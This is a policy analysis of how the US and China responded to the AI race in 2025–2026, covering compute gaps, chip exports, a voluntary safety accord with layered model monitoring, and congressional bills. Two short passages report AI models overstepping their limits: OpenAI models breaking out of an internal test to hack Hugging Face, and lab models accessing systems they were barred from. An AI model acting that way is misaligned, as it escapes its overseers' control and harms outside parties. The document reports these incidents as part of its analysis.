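Leaders also have to believe they can slow down without falling too far behind. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the United States can, because it has about nine times as much AI computing power as China. With more computing power, a country can run more AI researchers and experiments at once, and use more AI in its economy and, if needed, its armed forces. As AI does more of the research, the speed of progress depends more on computing power, so pacing might slow the United States only a little overall, or not at all.

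Parrack considers three ways this could go wrong. China might pool its computing power when the United States can't, export controls on chips might fail, or the United States might lose its lead by accident.

The rival's response matters too. *The US Can Slow Down AI and Stay Ahead of China* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, agrees that the United States could slow down but insists that it must get serious about securing restraint from China in return. A state that is behind has less reason to slow down alone, though it might gain from a joint limit that stops the leader from pulling further ahead.

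Whether leaders show restraint depends partly on how they measure the lead. A three-month pause would use up most of the American lead if that lead is measured as about three months of model development, but would hardly matter if it is measured as a ninefold advantage in computing power.

### Rules for coding each condition

Critics object that Schweller gives no clear rules for deciding when a leadership counts as divided or a society as cohesive. Without such rules, an analyst can nearly always find a disagreement to explain a weak response.

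The table below sets signs and cut-off points in advance. The cut-offs are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably choose different ones.

| Condition | Signs | Code high if | Code low if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elite consensus | Votes, budgets and decrees on AI | Two-thirds of each main party backs the central measures, or decrees and budgets keep the same goal for two years | Measures pass on party lines, or the government reverses its own decree within a year |
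| Elite cohesion | Dismissals, lawsuits and feuds among officials over other subjects | Officials who lose an argument carry out the decision | The same factions block each other on several unrelated subjects |
| Extractive capacity | Tax revenue, and delivery against targets in other fields | The state delivers two-thirds of what it promised on time, and large companies obey its orders | It delivers less than half, or companies ignore or outlast its orders |
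| Social cohesion | Polls, local votes and protests | Rival groups trust public institutions about equally, and local disputes end in bargains | Trust depends on which side is in power, or local refusals persist after a better offer |
| Regime vulnerability | Margins in parliament, approaching elections and protests | An election within a year could remove the government, or leaders drop policies after protests | Neither is true |

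The ratings for capacity and elite cohesion are based on evidence from outside AI, because basing them on the outcomes the theory predicts would be circular. Votes on AI can still be used as evidence of consensus, because the table predicts spending, finished projects and enforced rules rather than votes.

In a one-party state, legislative votes and polls are poor evidence of agreement, because the legislature votes almost unanimously and people may not answer polls frankly. Decrees, budgets and the conduct of provincial officials are better evidence. If those are missing, the case should be coded "unknown", because silence should not count as agreement.

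When the signs conflict, the code should be "mixed". A country that is mixed or unknown in two of the table's three columns gets no prediction. If most countries got no prediction, the theory would be of little use for AI even if no result contradicted it.

### The gap between models

Researchers also need to classify the outside pressure, because the theory gives domestic politics more influence when a threat is hard to assess. Most public comparisons are between the best Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download, and the best American closed models, which companies keep on their own servers.

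*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long ago a closed model first reached the score of the best open one. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model was 64 days behind. The gap grows by a day every day until a better open model appears, so it had reached 93 days by 3 December. The earlier Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 were 130 and 95 days behind at their releases, so by this measure China is catching up.

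Other measures don't show the same trend. In *Open-weight models*, the research group Epoch AI put the lag of open models from any country at around three months in October 2025. A study it published in May 2026 put the average since January at four months. Dan Wang, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, estimated in November 2026 that American laboratories lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the gap could reach nine months, partly because of a crackdown on distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

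The estimated gap also depends on the type of test. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public ones but eight to ten months on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Developers can tune a model to public tests, so the shorter estimates probably understate the gap.

The gap seems somewhat wider in cyber skills than on Raschka's general measure. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, reports tests of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. On 70 short hacking tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as American models released four months earlier. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, it got as far as a model released almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months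 through most of 2025.

The narrowing may not last. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open models will match the large jumps that two closed models made in April 2026. That October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's scale. The two results come from different tests, so they don't show that the gap has widened.

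The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found GLM-5.2 significantly weaker than the strongest closed American models. But a Chinese company's released models can understate what it can do. According to Maier (2026), Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi K3.1 Pro's ability to write working attacks before releasing it. American companies have unreleased models too, so the true gap between the two countries' best models could be larger or smaller than any of these figures.

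A model that is several months behind can still do harm. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each, in an offline test. A government worried about attacks on its networks should care about what the rival's model can do as well as how it ranks.

### The gap in computing power

The gap in computing power is much larger, and most of the evidence suggests it is widening. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts 72 percent of the AI computing power installed since 2022 in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. An older Epoch AI dataset put China's share of the performance of large computing clusters at 15 percent in May 2025, but it measured something different, so the lower figure is only weak evidence that China's share has fallen.

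Smuggling is the main uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That share is falling, and it excludes smuggled chips. A separate estimate puts the smuggled amount at the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million Nvidia H100s, a leading AI chip. The median, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total computing power for AI. By a rough calculation from these figures, including smuggled chips would raise the Chinese share to between 6 and 11 percent.

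Chinese factories are unlikely to close the gap soon. Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, to produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps around 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI data centres. They estimate that it has roughly 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest, in Tennessee, and expect it to remain far behind until at least 2028.

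National totals of computing power can mislead, because each model is trained by one company using its own share of the chips. *Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, gives this as a reason China might be only three to six months behind with a fifth of America's computing power. Suppose, hypothetically, that six American companies had 12 units each, 72 in total, and China had 10. If China pooled its units in one project, it would nearly match any one of those companies. Rival companies and provinces would have to give up their chips, so whether China could do this depends on its elite cohesion and state capacity. A pooled project might still fall short, because Epoch AI estimates that all Chinese companies together own less computing power than any one of the largest American cloud companies.

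These measures suggest that the pressure on China is high and, in chips, probably rising. The United States leads on every measure, but estimates of its lead in models range from about two to ten months, so the pressure on it is moderate and harder to judge. Domestic politics should therefore shape the American response more than the Chinese one. If a Chinese model took first place on private benchmarks, the pressure on the United States would count as high, and the theory would predict that disagreements in Washington matter less.

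## How the United States has responded, 2025 to 2026

Since Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, his administration has promised to win the AI race, approved sales of advanced chips to China, and asked six companies to regulate themselves.

### Public money and private money

The table lists some of the main American public programmes alongside the capital spending of Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta, the biggest builders of data centres. The public sums cover different periods, and the company figures include warehouses and offices, so the comparison is only rough.

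| | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants for chip factories | $39 billion | several years from 2022 |
| Pentagon request for autonomous systems | $13.4 billion | fiscal 2026 |
| Pentagon contracts with four AI companies | up to $0.8 billion | from July 2025 |
| Early awards under the Genesis Mission | about $0.3 billion | December 2025 |
| Capital spending of the four companies | about $400 billion | 2025 |
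| Their plans as of early 2026 | about $650 billion | 2026 |

The public sums come to about $54 billion, an amount the four companies spent in less than two months of 2025. Technology companies are also borrowing heavily. Oracle sold $18 billion of bonds in September 2025, and Meta sold $30 billion the next month.

The Genesis Mission, which Trump launched in November 2025, directs the Department of Energy to link the national laboratories' supercomputers and scientific data so that AI can speed up research. It draws mostly on machines and data that the government already had. The government also bought a tenth of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025 without committing new money, because the $8.9 billion it paid came entirely from grants it had already awarded to the company. It may take stakes in AI companies too. *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, a briefing from the AI policy newsletter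 Transformer, reports that by June 2026 senior officials had discussed taking stakes in the major AI companies, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested giving the government shares voluntarily.

The table doesn't include tax relief. A July 2025 law raised the tax credit for chip factories from 25 to 35 percent and let companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment at once. Suppose companies buy $300 billion of servers and would otherwise deduct a fifth of the cost each year. At a 21 percent tax rate, they put off about $50 billion of tax, and at 5 percent interest the delay is worth nearly $6 billion to them. That saving helps, but it wouldn't decide whether a company builds a data centre.

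Public money has contributed little to the AI boom. Government funding matters more for work that companies have no reason to pay for, but the government spends very little on it. CAISI, the government office that tests frontier models, has had a budget of roughly $10 million a year.

### What Washington can steer

The federal government has more influence over where and how fast companies build. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to speed up federal permits for data centres, and the Department of Energy has offered land at several of its sites. The department has also used emergency powers to stop old power plants from closing.

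States and counties control most of the other decisions about building data centres. The federal government can order a coal plant to stay open, but it can't make a county accept a data centre. New York's governor has signed a one-year moratorium on new data centres that use more than 50 megawatts, according to Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic*. Pennsylvania requires developers who want state permits to get local approval first and to make binding commitments on energy costs and the environment. *Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win* (2026) reports that state lawmakers are proposing restrictions at a record pace.

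Buying AI gives the government only limited control over it. In early 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop limits on military use of its models for mass surveillance of Americans and in fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic sued. The episode fits Şahin's account of a military that depends on private firms.

Export rules give Washington its firmest grip on the industry, because Nvidia can't sell an advanced chip to China without a licence.

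### Selling chips to the rival

Nvidia designed its H20 chip to comply with earlier American limits on exports to China. In April 2025 the administration required a licence for the H20 anyway, which stopped sales. It reversed that decision in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. In December Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for 25 percent. By the measure used in the export rules, the H200 has more than six times the H20's performance. A January 2026 rule then limited sales to China to half the volume sold to American customers.

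The government's income from the sales is too small to explain the policy. If Nvidia sold $10 billion of H200s to China, the government would receive $2.5 billion, which it spends in about three hours. Officials had other reasons for allowing the sales. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, argued that selling China enough chips would keep its developers dependent on American technology. The chips were also useful in trade talks, because China had restricted exports of the rare-earth magnets that American factories need.

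The argument about dependence is a security argument and may be right, but it doesn't justify charging a fee. A payment doesn't make the H200 any safer in Chinese hands, and if the chip isn't dangerous there, Nvidia shouldn't need a licence to sell it. The administration's own AI Action Plan, published nine days after Nvidia announced the H20 reversal, described denying advanced computing power to adversaries as a matter of national security. China's own limits on buying Nvidia chips have since prevented some of the sales that American rules no longer prevent.

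Congress has been stricter than the White House on chip sales to China. In October 2025 the Senate put the GAIN AI Act into its version of the annual defence bill, as Transformer's *We’re all behind The Curve* reported. The act would have made chipmakers serve American customers before selling to China, but negotiators dropped it from the final law. In January 2026 a House committee voted 42 to 2 for a separate bill that would let Congress block such sales. Later that year, three more chip bills aimed at China were reportedly heading into the Senate's next defence bill.

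If the final bill keeps strong limits, Congress will have put security ahead of Nvidia's sales. If negotiators remove them again, that will suggest broad agreement in committee has little effect when the president and Nvidia both oppose the limits. Still, the mood has turned against Nvidia. In early December, members of both parties questioned its chief executive, Jensen Huang, about chips that reached China through a company called Megaspeed. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that Huang said he had not known. They expect subpoenas for Nvidia's board.

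### Agreement on the goal, disagreement on state laws

The AI Action Plan of July 2025, titled *Winning the Race*, had three parts, on speeding up innovation, building data centres and power supply, and selling American AI abroad. It treated regulation mainly as an obstacle, though it also called for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to test frontier models for national security risks. Few politicians in either party objected to the aim of staying ahead of China.

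Many lawmakers and voters opposed the White House's main remedy, stopping states from writing their own AI rules. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes the early attempts. The first was a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which its backers later cut to five years and applied only to states that wanted federal broadband money. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025. Supporters tried again that autumn through the defence bill, and more than 200 lawmakers urged congressional leaders to leave it out. In a YouGov poll for the Institute for Family Studies, 57 percent of voters opposed the attempt, 19 percent supported it and 24 percent were unsure.

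After Congress again refused to override state AI laws, Trump signed an order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to challenge them in court (Transformer, *We're in the dumbest timeline*). An executive order can't override state laws itself, so this was a weaker tool than the legislation Congress had refused to pass.

### Whether a shock changed minds

Borges and colleagues expect leaders to reassess their policies after a shock. The AI event most likely to count as such a shock came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its model Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software. Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to the model, so that they could fix the flaws first.

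The government's behaviour changed within weeks. The administration had campaigned against AI rules but was now "sort of" regulating the release of models, according to Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. At the start of June, Trump signed an order that set up voluntary testing and asked companies to give the government early access to frontier models. In the same week, according to Khan (2026) in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, OpenAI published its own plan for federal rules, Altman met congressional leaders, and Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill. In December, Hashim and colleagues described a bill requiring approval before every release as more or less writing the administration's current approach into law.

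The leaders' ranking of dangers changed much less. In June Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the biggest risk to America in AI was China getting ahead (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). On 8 September he said that if China pulled away in AI, "nothing else would matter". A week later he told Congress that Mythos was a step towards artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. He concluded that the United States needed more open-source models to compete with China's (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*). He thought more highly of the technology because of Mythos, and that made the race more important to him.

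The change has other possible causes besides the shock. An election was approaching, the public was uneasy about AI, and other incidents followed. In July, OpenAI models broke out of an internal test and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the same week, according to Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, Obernolte and Trahan introduced their FRONTIER Act, which would let the government suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. They had been drafting it since at least June, so the hack can't have prompted it.

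Eight months after the Mythos announcement, Congress had passed no law on the safety of frontier models. That isn't slow compared with its response to Sputnik, when it took almost ten months to create NASA, but Congress showed little sign of hurry. Irwin (2026), in *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount*, pointed out that the Senate was on its summer recess until mid-September while reports of AI incidents accumulated.

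### The call to slow down

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay asking companies and governments to slow the growth of AI capabilities. He warned that people could lose control of AI systems, and that attackers could use them for cyberattacks and bioterrorism. He called for international cooperation and for outside evaluators to work inside AI laboratories. He said Anthropic would accept such evaluators even if no other company did. Sam Altman and Elon Musk said they shared his concerns. Altman also said he would delay OpenAI's stock market listing until at least 2027 on safety grounds.

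The replies came the next day, and NPR's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) collects several. Trump called the warnings exaggerated and blamed unnamed "negative forces". He said the United States was ahead of China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". House Speaker Mike Johnson rejected a moratorium because "China will overlap us", and said Congress would lose the race if it rushed into regulation. He wanted the companies to sit down with lawmakers and find a balance. *Johnson calls for AI solutions but says Congress won't take the lead* (Phifer, 2026) quotes him urging resistance to "some sort of emergency moratorium".

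Johnson's reply treated a moratorium and a safety rule as much the same thing. But a rule that places an evaluator in a laboratory to report incidents might delay a release by a few weeks, while a moratorium would stop the work altogether.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, instead told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models frightened them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He also suspected their motives, since they could face huge liability claims if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. Sacks was right that a company can withhold a product it believes is dangerous. But a company that slows down alone gives up its lead without removing most of the risk, as in Gan's model. If fear of lawsuits makes companies careful, as Sacks implied, stronger liability would make them more careful.

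In early October, Bessent said that AI alarmism without solutions was not leadership and that the laboratories had to own their risks (Stan, 2026, *Bessent says AI alarmism without solutions is not leadership*). By then he had proposed a system of incident alerts to China. According to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), the dialogue he described in November covers testing and serious incidents but includes no promise to slow down.

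Congress was no closer to agreement. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) found that OpenAI was the laboratory most supportive of bipartisan talks in the Senate Commerce Committee. At one extreme, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had announced a bill to ban superintelligence.

### The accord

Trump's answer to the laboratories came on 29 September. He and the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and Nvidia, together with OpenAI's president and Musk for xAI, signed a two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Microsoft and Amazon were not among the signatories. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out four layers of control that each company should establish:

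- internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and in use
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who also checks them
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems

This is roughly how banks organise their control of financial risk, and it's a sensible design, but the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said the companies should police themselves. Duball concluded in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States would stick to self-regulation. Speaker Mike Johnson, who attended the meeting, called it one of the most historic gatherings ever held (*Speaker Johnson Addresses Press Following Meeting with President Trump*, 2026).

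On the same day, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". The order left the legal definition unchanged and gave his science adviser, Michael Kratsios, 60 days to draft a new one. Trump had asked his social media followers to choose between two names, and 65 percent of more than 50,000 votes went to "super intelligence" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*). The renaming changed nothing that a rival state would notice, but it may confuse debate about superintelligence in the older sense.

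In early October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy. It has four leaders, who answer to Trump and his chief of staff:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who chairs it
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission
- Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer
- Scott Kupor, the head of the federal personnel office

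Trump put keeping America's lead first and protecting Americans' interests second in his announcement, which Open Magazine's *Trump Announces ‘Super Intelligence Force’ to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026) reports. None of the four is from the Commerce Department, which runs CAISI.

The force set some deadlines for the accord. By 31 December 2026, each company has agreed to form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum internal standards in place and will aim to have its board committee meet. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges remain voluntary and that nobody has set a date for the auditors to finish. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring an auditor even if the auditor doesn't report until 2028.

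### Three bills

By December 2026 members of Congress had produced three serious bills on frontier AI. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee the testing of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The table is based on the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act (revised) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Senator Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Lori Trahan (Democrat) |
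| Who tests the models | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent organisations | Independent organisations |
| Rules for release | Models must meet federal safety standards, and the commerce secretary can block them | Companies need approval before release | No binding federal standards |
| Pace of development | The regulator can limit growth in capabilities or in the inputs to development | No direct limits | No direct limits |

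None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that as recently as October, many Democrats would not consider the original FRONTIER Act because it would have done so. Adam Thierer, an analyst who favours light regulation, predicted then that no compromise was possible unless Democrats gave way on state laws. The bills have since moved the other way, which may make them harder to pass. Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes the SAFE AI Act as "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. It is also the only one of the three with a Republican sponsor, since Obernolte has not signed up to Trahan's new version.

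The SAFE AI Act goes furthest, because its limits on pace could in effect ban fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models harm third parties in unintended ways. The power to halt a dangerous model would apply almost at once, but most of the act's measures would start only 18 months after it became law, which is as long as the whole race lasts in Gan's main scenario.

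Companies are lobbying hard over the details of AI legislation, and even a company that sincerely wants everyone to slow down can write rules that suit itself. Amodei gave $1 million to Public First, a political fund that backs candidates who favour AI safety rules. His company, Anthropic, also circulated its own draft bill, which Politico published in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and arguably a step back from current law.

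### What voters want

Americans are worried about AI whatever their party. In a Quinnipiac poll cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), 91 percent wanted safety guardrails, 74 percent did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do them more harm than good in daily life. Support for guardrails must cross party lines, because even if the other 9 percent all belonged to one party with a third of the public, nearly three-quarters of that party would still want them. A poll that Transformer published in December found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown. People often agree to a slowdown in a poll that doesn't mention the downsides, so the support may be weaker than it looks.

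Votes on data centres are better evidence, because voters who chose to restrict them gave up tax revenue and construction work for their towns. On 3 November 2026 voters in ten states decided 41 measures to restrict data centres, by CNBC's count. The industry won only one, in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents complained about electricity bills, water and pollution.

In March 2026 the big technology companies promised at the White House to pay for the power their data centres need. This should have removed one of the main objections, higher electricity bills, but voters still rejected the data centres. Either they didn't believe the promise, which nobody can enforce, or bills weren't their main concern.

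Democrats won control of Congress in the same elections, and Sanders said AI had been a major issue across the country. The economy and Trump probably mattered more. The new majority takes over in January 2027 but will still need Republican votes and the president's signature to pass a law on AI.

### Coding the American case

The table applies the rules set earlier.

| Condition | Main evidence | Code |
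|---|---|---|
| Elite consensus | The goal of leading has held for almost two years, but the government reversed its own H20 restriction in three months | Mixed |
| Elite cohesion | The parties shut the government down for 43 days in late 2025 in a dispute over health insurance subsidies | Low |
| Extractive capacity | The government borrows easily, but in mid-2025 the Army was making about 40,000 artillery shells a month against a target of 100,000 for that autumn | Mixed |
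| Social cohesion | Trust in the federal government rises and falls with the president's party, and local refusals continued after the offer on power bills | Low |
| Regime vulnerability | The midterms threatened the governing party's majority in Congress, which it lost | High in 2026 |

Consensus and capacity are both mixed, so the rules give no prediction for the United States. This is a disappointing result for the theory, but the codes still narrow the possibilities. In the earlier table, low cohesion never leads to sustained acceleration by the government or to full restraint, which leaves duplication, policy reversals, partial restraint and announcements without delivery.

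The record since 2025 contains most of the patterns the theory predicts. The reversals on chips are the clearest example. The accord could turn out to be an announcement that is never carried out, and whether the auditors' deadline is met will be an early sign. Duplication is harder to judge. The Super Intelligence Force, CAISI, Kratsios's office and several states all have some responsibility for frontier AI, but the force is supposed to coordinate the federal work. If it succeeds, that will count against the theory. Six of the nine rows in the table are compatible with low cohesion, so a match with one of them is only weak evidence.

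The code for regime vulnerability fits the US response better because it predicts delay. In September, with elections seven weeks away, the leaders of the governing party avoided binding rules on popular technology companies and then signed an accord that imposed no burden on anyone. But given what they had said about regulation since 2025, they might have done the same without an election.

The oddest feature of the American case is that private companies are paying for the sustained acceleration. The state is too divided to have organised a $400 billion programme, but it hasn't needed to. It would have to be more united to slow that spending down.

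### Is the race an excuse?

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) that governments give up safety rules in the name of an AI race and end up less safe. Abiri thinks an AI lead lasts only months and good rules don't slow innovation much. In this account, deregulation survives because it suits companies that dislike accountability and politicians who like simple stories, and when one country deregulates, the other treats that as a reason to do the same.

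US leaders show several signs of overselling the race. They state the worst case as fact, as Bessent did when he said there would be "no day after tomorrow" if China won. Their conclusions also don't change with the evidence. Trump said the United States was ahead and concluded that it must not slow down, while Johnson reached the same conclusion from the fear of falling behind. If both being ahead and being nearly overtaken are reasons to avoid regulation, then the size of the lead doesn't affect the argument.

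The gap between what the administration said about the race and what it did is the most telling. When the race would have justified a restriction that hurt an American company, the administration relaxed the restriction and took a share of the revenue. It cited the race as a reason to oppose state laws, safety rules and limits on data centres, all of which cost companies money. In 1949, Truman's officials also described a grave danger while cutting the budget for meeting it.

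The rivalry is still real, and Chinese models are only months behind. People who want AI rules also fear losing the race. Amy Kremer, a Republican critic of the data-centre boom, wants guardrails that protect workers and children "while making sure China doesn't win the AI race", according to *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026). Members of Congress also use the race to argue for chip controls that would cost Nvidia billions, so it is more than a lobbyist's slogan.

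The administration that used race talk most also began to review models before release, so Abiri's argument describes the treatment of binding rules better than it describes American policy as a whole. The argument also needs more evidence that rules do little to slow developers. California's law on frontier AI, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and the companies went on releasing stronger models all year. But that doesn't show how companies would fare under a stricter law like the SAFE AI Act, which would aim to slow them down.

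### Too much and too little

The chip sales look like an underreaction to China. Computing power is the largest American lead, and the administration knew its value, having called it a matter of national security. The sales also hurt people who want restraint, because Parrack's case for pacing rests on the ninefold American advantage in computing power, and each chip sold to China reduces the room the United States has to slow down. Nvidia gained from the sales, and the trade negotiators may have too. The harm so far is limited because China has bought few of the chips, but American officials can't take credit for that.

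The campaign against state laws looks like an overreaction. It tried to remove the main binding rules on frontier AI to save companies some paperwork. Its supporters reasonably worry about fifty different sets of rules, which would burden small firms most. One strong federal standard would address that worry, but the ten-year ban proposed in 2025 did not include one.

The accord looks like an underreaction to the technology. In the earlier illustrative figures, the harm from an accident was four times the value of the lead. On those figures, a binding rule is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of leading by less than four percentage points for each point it takes off the chance of an accident. Outside audits would probably meet that condition easily, since they might delay a release by only weeks. Evidence of the risk was also available. By September, three of the signatories had disclosed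 that their own models had accessed systems they were not supposed to, and the heads of leading laboratories had publicly asked for help. Officials could fairly discount some of this as self-interest. But a testing office with about $10 million a year can't give them an independent assessment, and they could have funded one that would.

Federal spending to speed up AI development seems about right, mostly because companies spend so much that more public money would change little. Whether the companies are building too much is a matter for their shareholders and lenders, unless a crash would also hurt everyone else.

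New York's moratorium on data centres is a small loss for the country, because companies can build in other states. Even if the country needs the computing power, a town can rationally refuse a data centre that would bring it a higher electricity bill and a few hundred permanent jobs. Federal officials could offer such towns better terms, with guarantees that a court would enforce. People in other countries get no offer and had no vote in November, though an accident in an American laboratory could harm them as badly as it harmed Americans.

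## How China has responded, 2025 to 2026

According to the theory, domestic politics has less influence in China than in the United States because China is behind in both models and chips. Chinese policy should therefore fit China's position better than American policy fits America's. China's leaders also run much more of the national AI effort through the state.

### The plan and the money

In March 2026 the Chinese government published its 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities up to 2030. Martin Chorzempa counts 52 mentions of AI in it, compared with six in the 2021 plan. His count appears in *Forum: Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (Costigan and Webster, eds., 2026), a collection of specialists' assessments from Stanford University's DigiChina project. The government promises national computing clusters, shared data sets and cheaper computing for small firms. It also promises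 "unconventional measures", in EUCLERA's English translation, for chips and other weak links in the supply chain.

China's headline research target is for spending on research and development to grow by more than 7 percent a year, according to the excerpts in Liao's *China's Fifteenth Five-Year Plan*. Spending would then be at least 40 percent higher after five years, but the previous plan set the same minimum growth rate. A government starting a crash programme would probably have raised the minimum.

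China's main AI programme, "AI Plus", aims to put AI to work in science, industry, public services and government. Under guidelines from August 2025, adoption of new smart devices and AI agents should exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030. Particle.news' *China Elevates 'AI Plus' in Five-Year Plan* describes the 2030 target as bringing AI into 90 percent of the economy, which goes further than the guidelines. Officials have not clearly explained how they will measure adoption.

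The table lists the largest sums, converted at seven yuan to the dollar. Adding them up would count some money twice, because the chip fund also invests in the AI fund.

| Programme | Promised | Known use of the money |
|---|---|---|
| Third national chip fund (2024) | 344 billion yuan ($49 billion) | Two sub-funds totalling about 164 billion yuan by early 2025 |
| National AI industry fund (2025) | 60 billion yuan ($9 billion) | No published total |
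| National venture fund (December 2025) | about 1 trillion yuan ($143 billion), over 20 years | About 100 billion yuan from the central government to start |
| Bank of China support for AI firms (2025) | 1 trillion yuan over five years | No published total; much of it is loans that firms must repay |

These are mostly promises spread over many years. Six state banks agreed to provide a third of the chip fund's capital, but they have ten years to pay it. Much of the venture fund's trillion yuan is supposed to come from local governments and private investors. Bank of America's estimate for 2025 is a better guide to actual spending. It put all Chinese capital spending on AI at 600 to 700 billion yuan, of which the state would provide about 400 billion. Four American companies spent at least four times the Chinese total that year.

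Some of the most effective support comes from outside state funds. Paul Triolo, writing in the DigiChina forum, reports that loans to small and medium-sized technology firms had reached 3.63 trillion yuan by the end of 2025, and that some large banks aim to increase lending to innovative companies by around 30 percent. Charles Sun describes two subsidies for Chinese chips. Some data centres that use the chips reportedly pay up to 50 percent less for electricity, and the finance ministry has proposed a 20 percent discount for domestic products when officials compare bids for government contracts. A Chinese bid of 120 would then count as 96 and beat a foreign bid of 100.

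The electricity subsidy can make up for a Chinese chip's higher electricity use. If the chip needs 40 percent more electricity than an Nvidia chip for the same work, its electricity bill at half price is still 30 percent lower than the Nvidia chip's at full price. But electricity is only part of the cost of running a data centre, so the subsidy wouldn't be enough for a company that needed the better chip.

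Sun thinks companies now follow these incentives before anyone orders them to. Z.ai, then known as Zhipu, adapted its models to chips from Huawei and Cambricon before the plan was final, because public contracts more or less required it. Sun adds that if the state has picked the wrong technology, everyone will have followed that choice.

### Idle data centres and indebted provinces

Chinese local governments have built far more computing centres than they can use well. Kendra Schaefer, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, writes that they raced to meet regional and national targets, often without checking demand, local grid capacity or access to renewable power. In March 2025 MIT Technology Review cited Chinese press reports that up to 80 percent of the new computing capacity was unused. Reuters put usage at 20 to 30 percent that July. Demand for AI has grown a lot since then, so usage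 is probably higher now.

China can be short of chips and still have idle ones, because many local data centres are far from their customers or mix brands of chip that don't work well together. Schaefer points to low cloud use as another cause. Only about 28 percent of potential users in China rely on cloud services, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States, because state companies and government agencies prefer to own their machines. As a result, hundreds of small centres compete for scarce chips and run them less efficiently than Alibaba or Huawei would.

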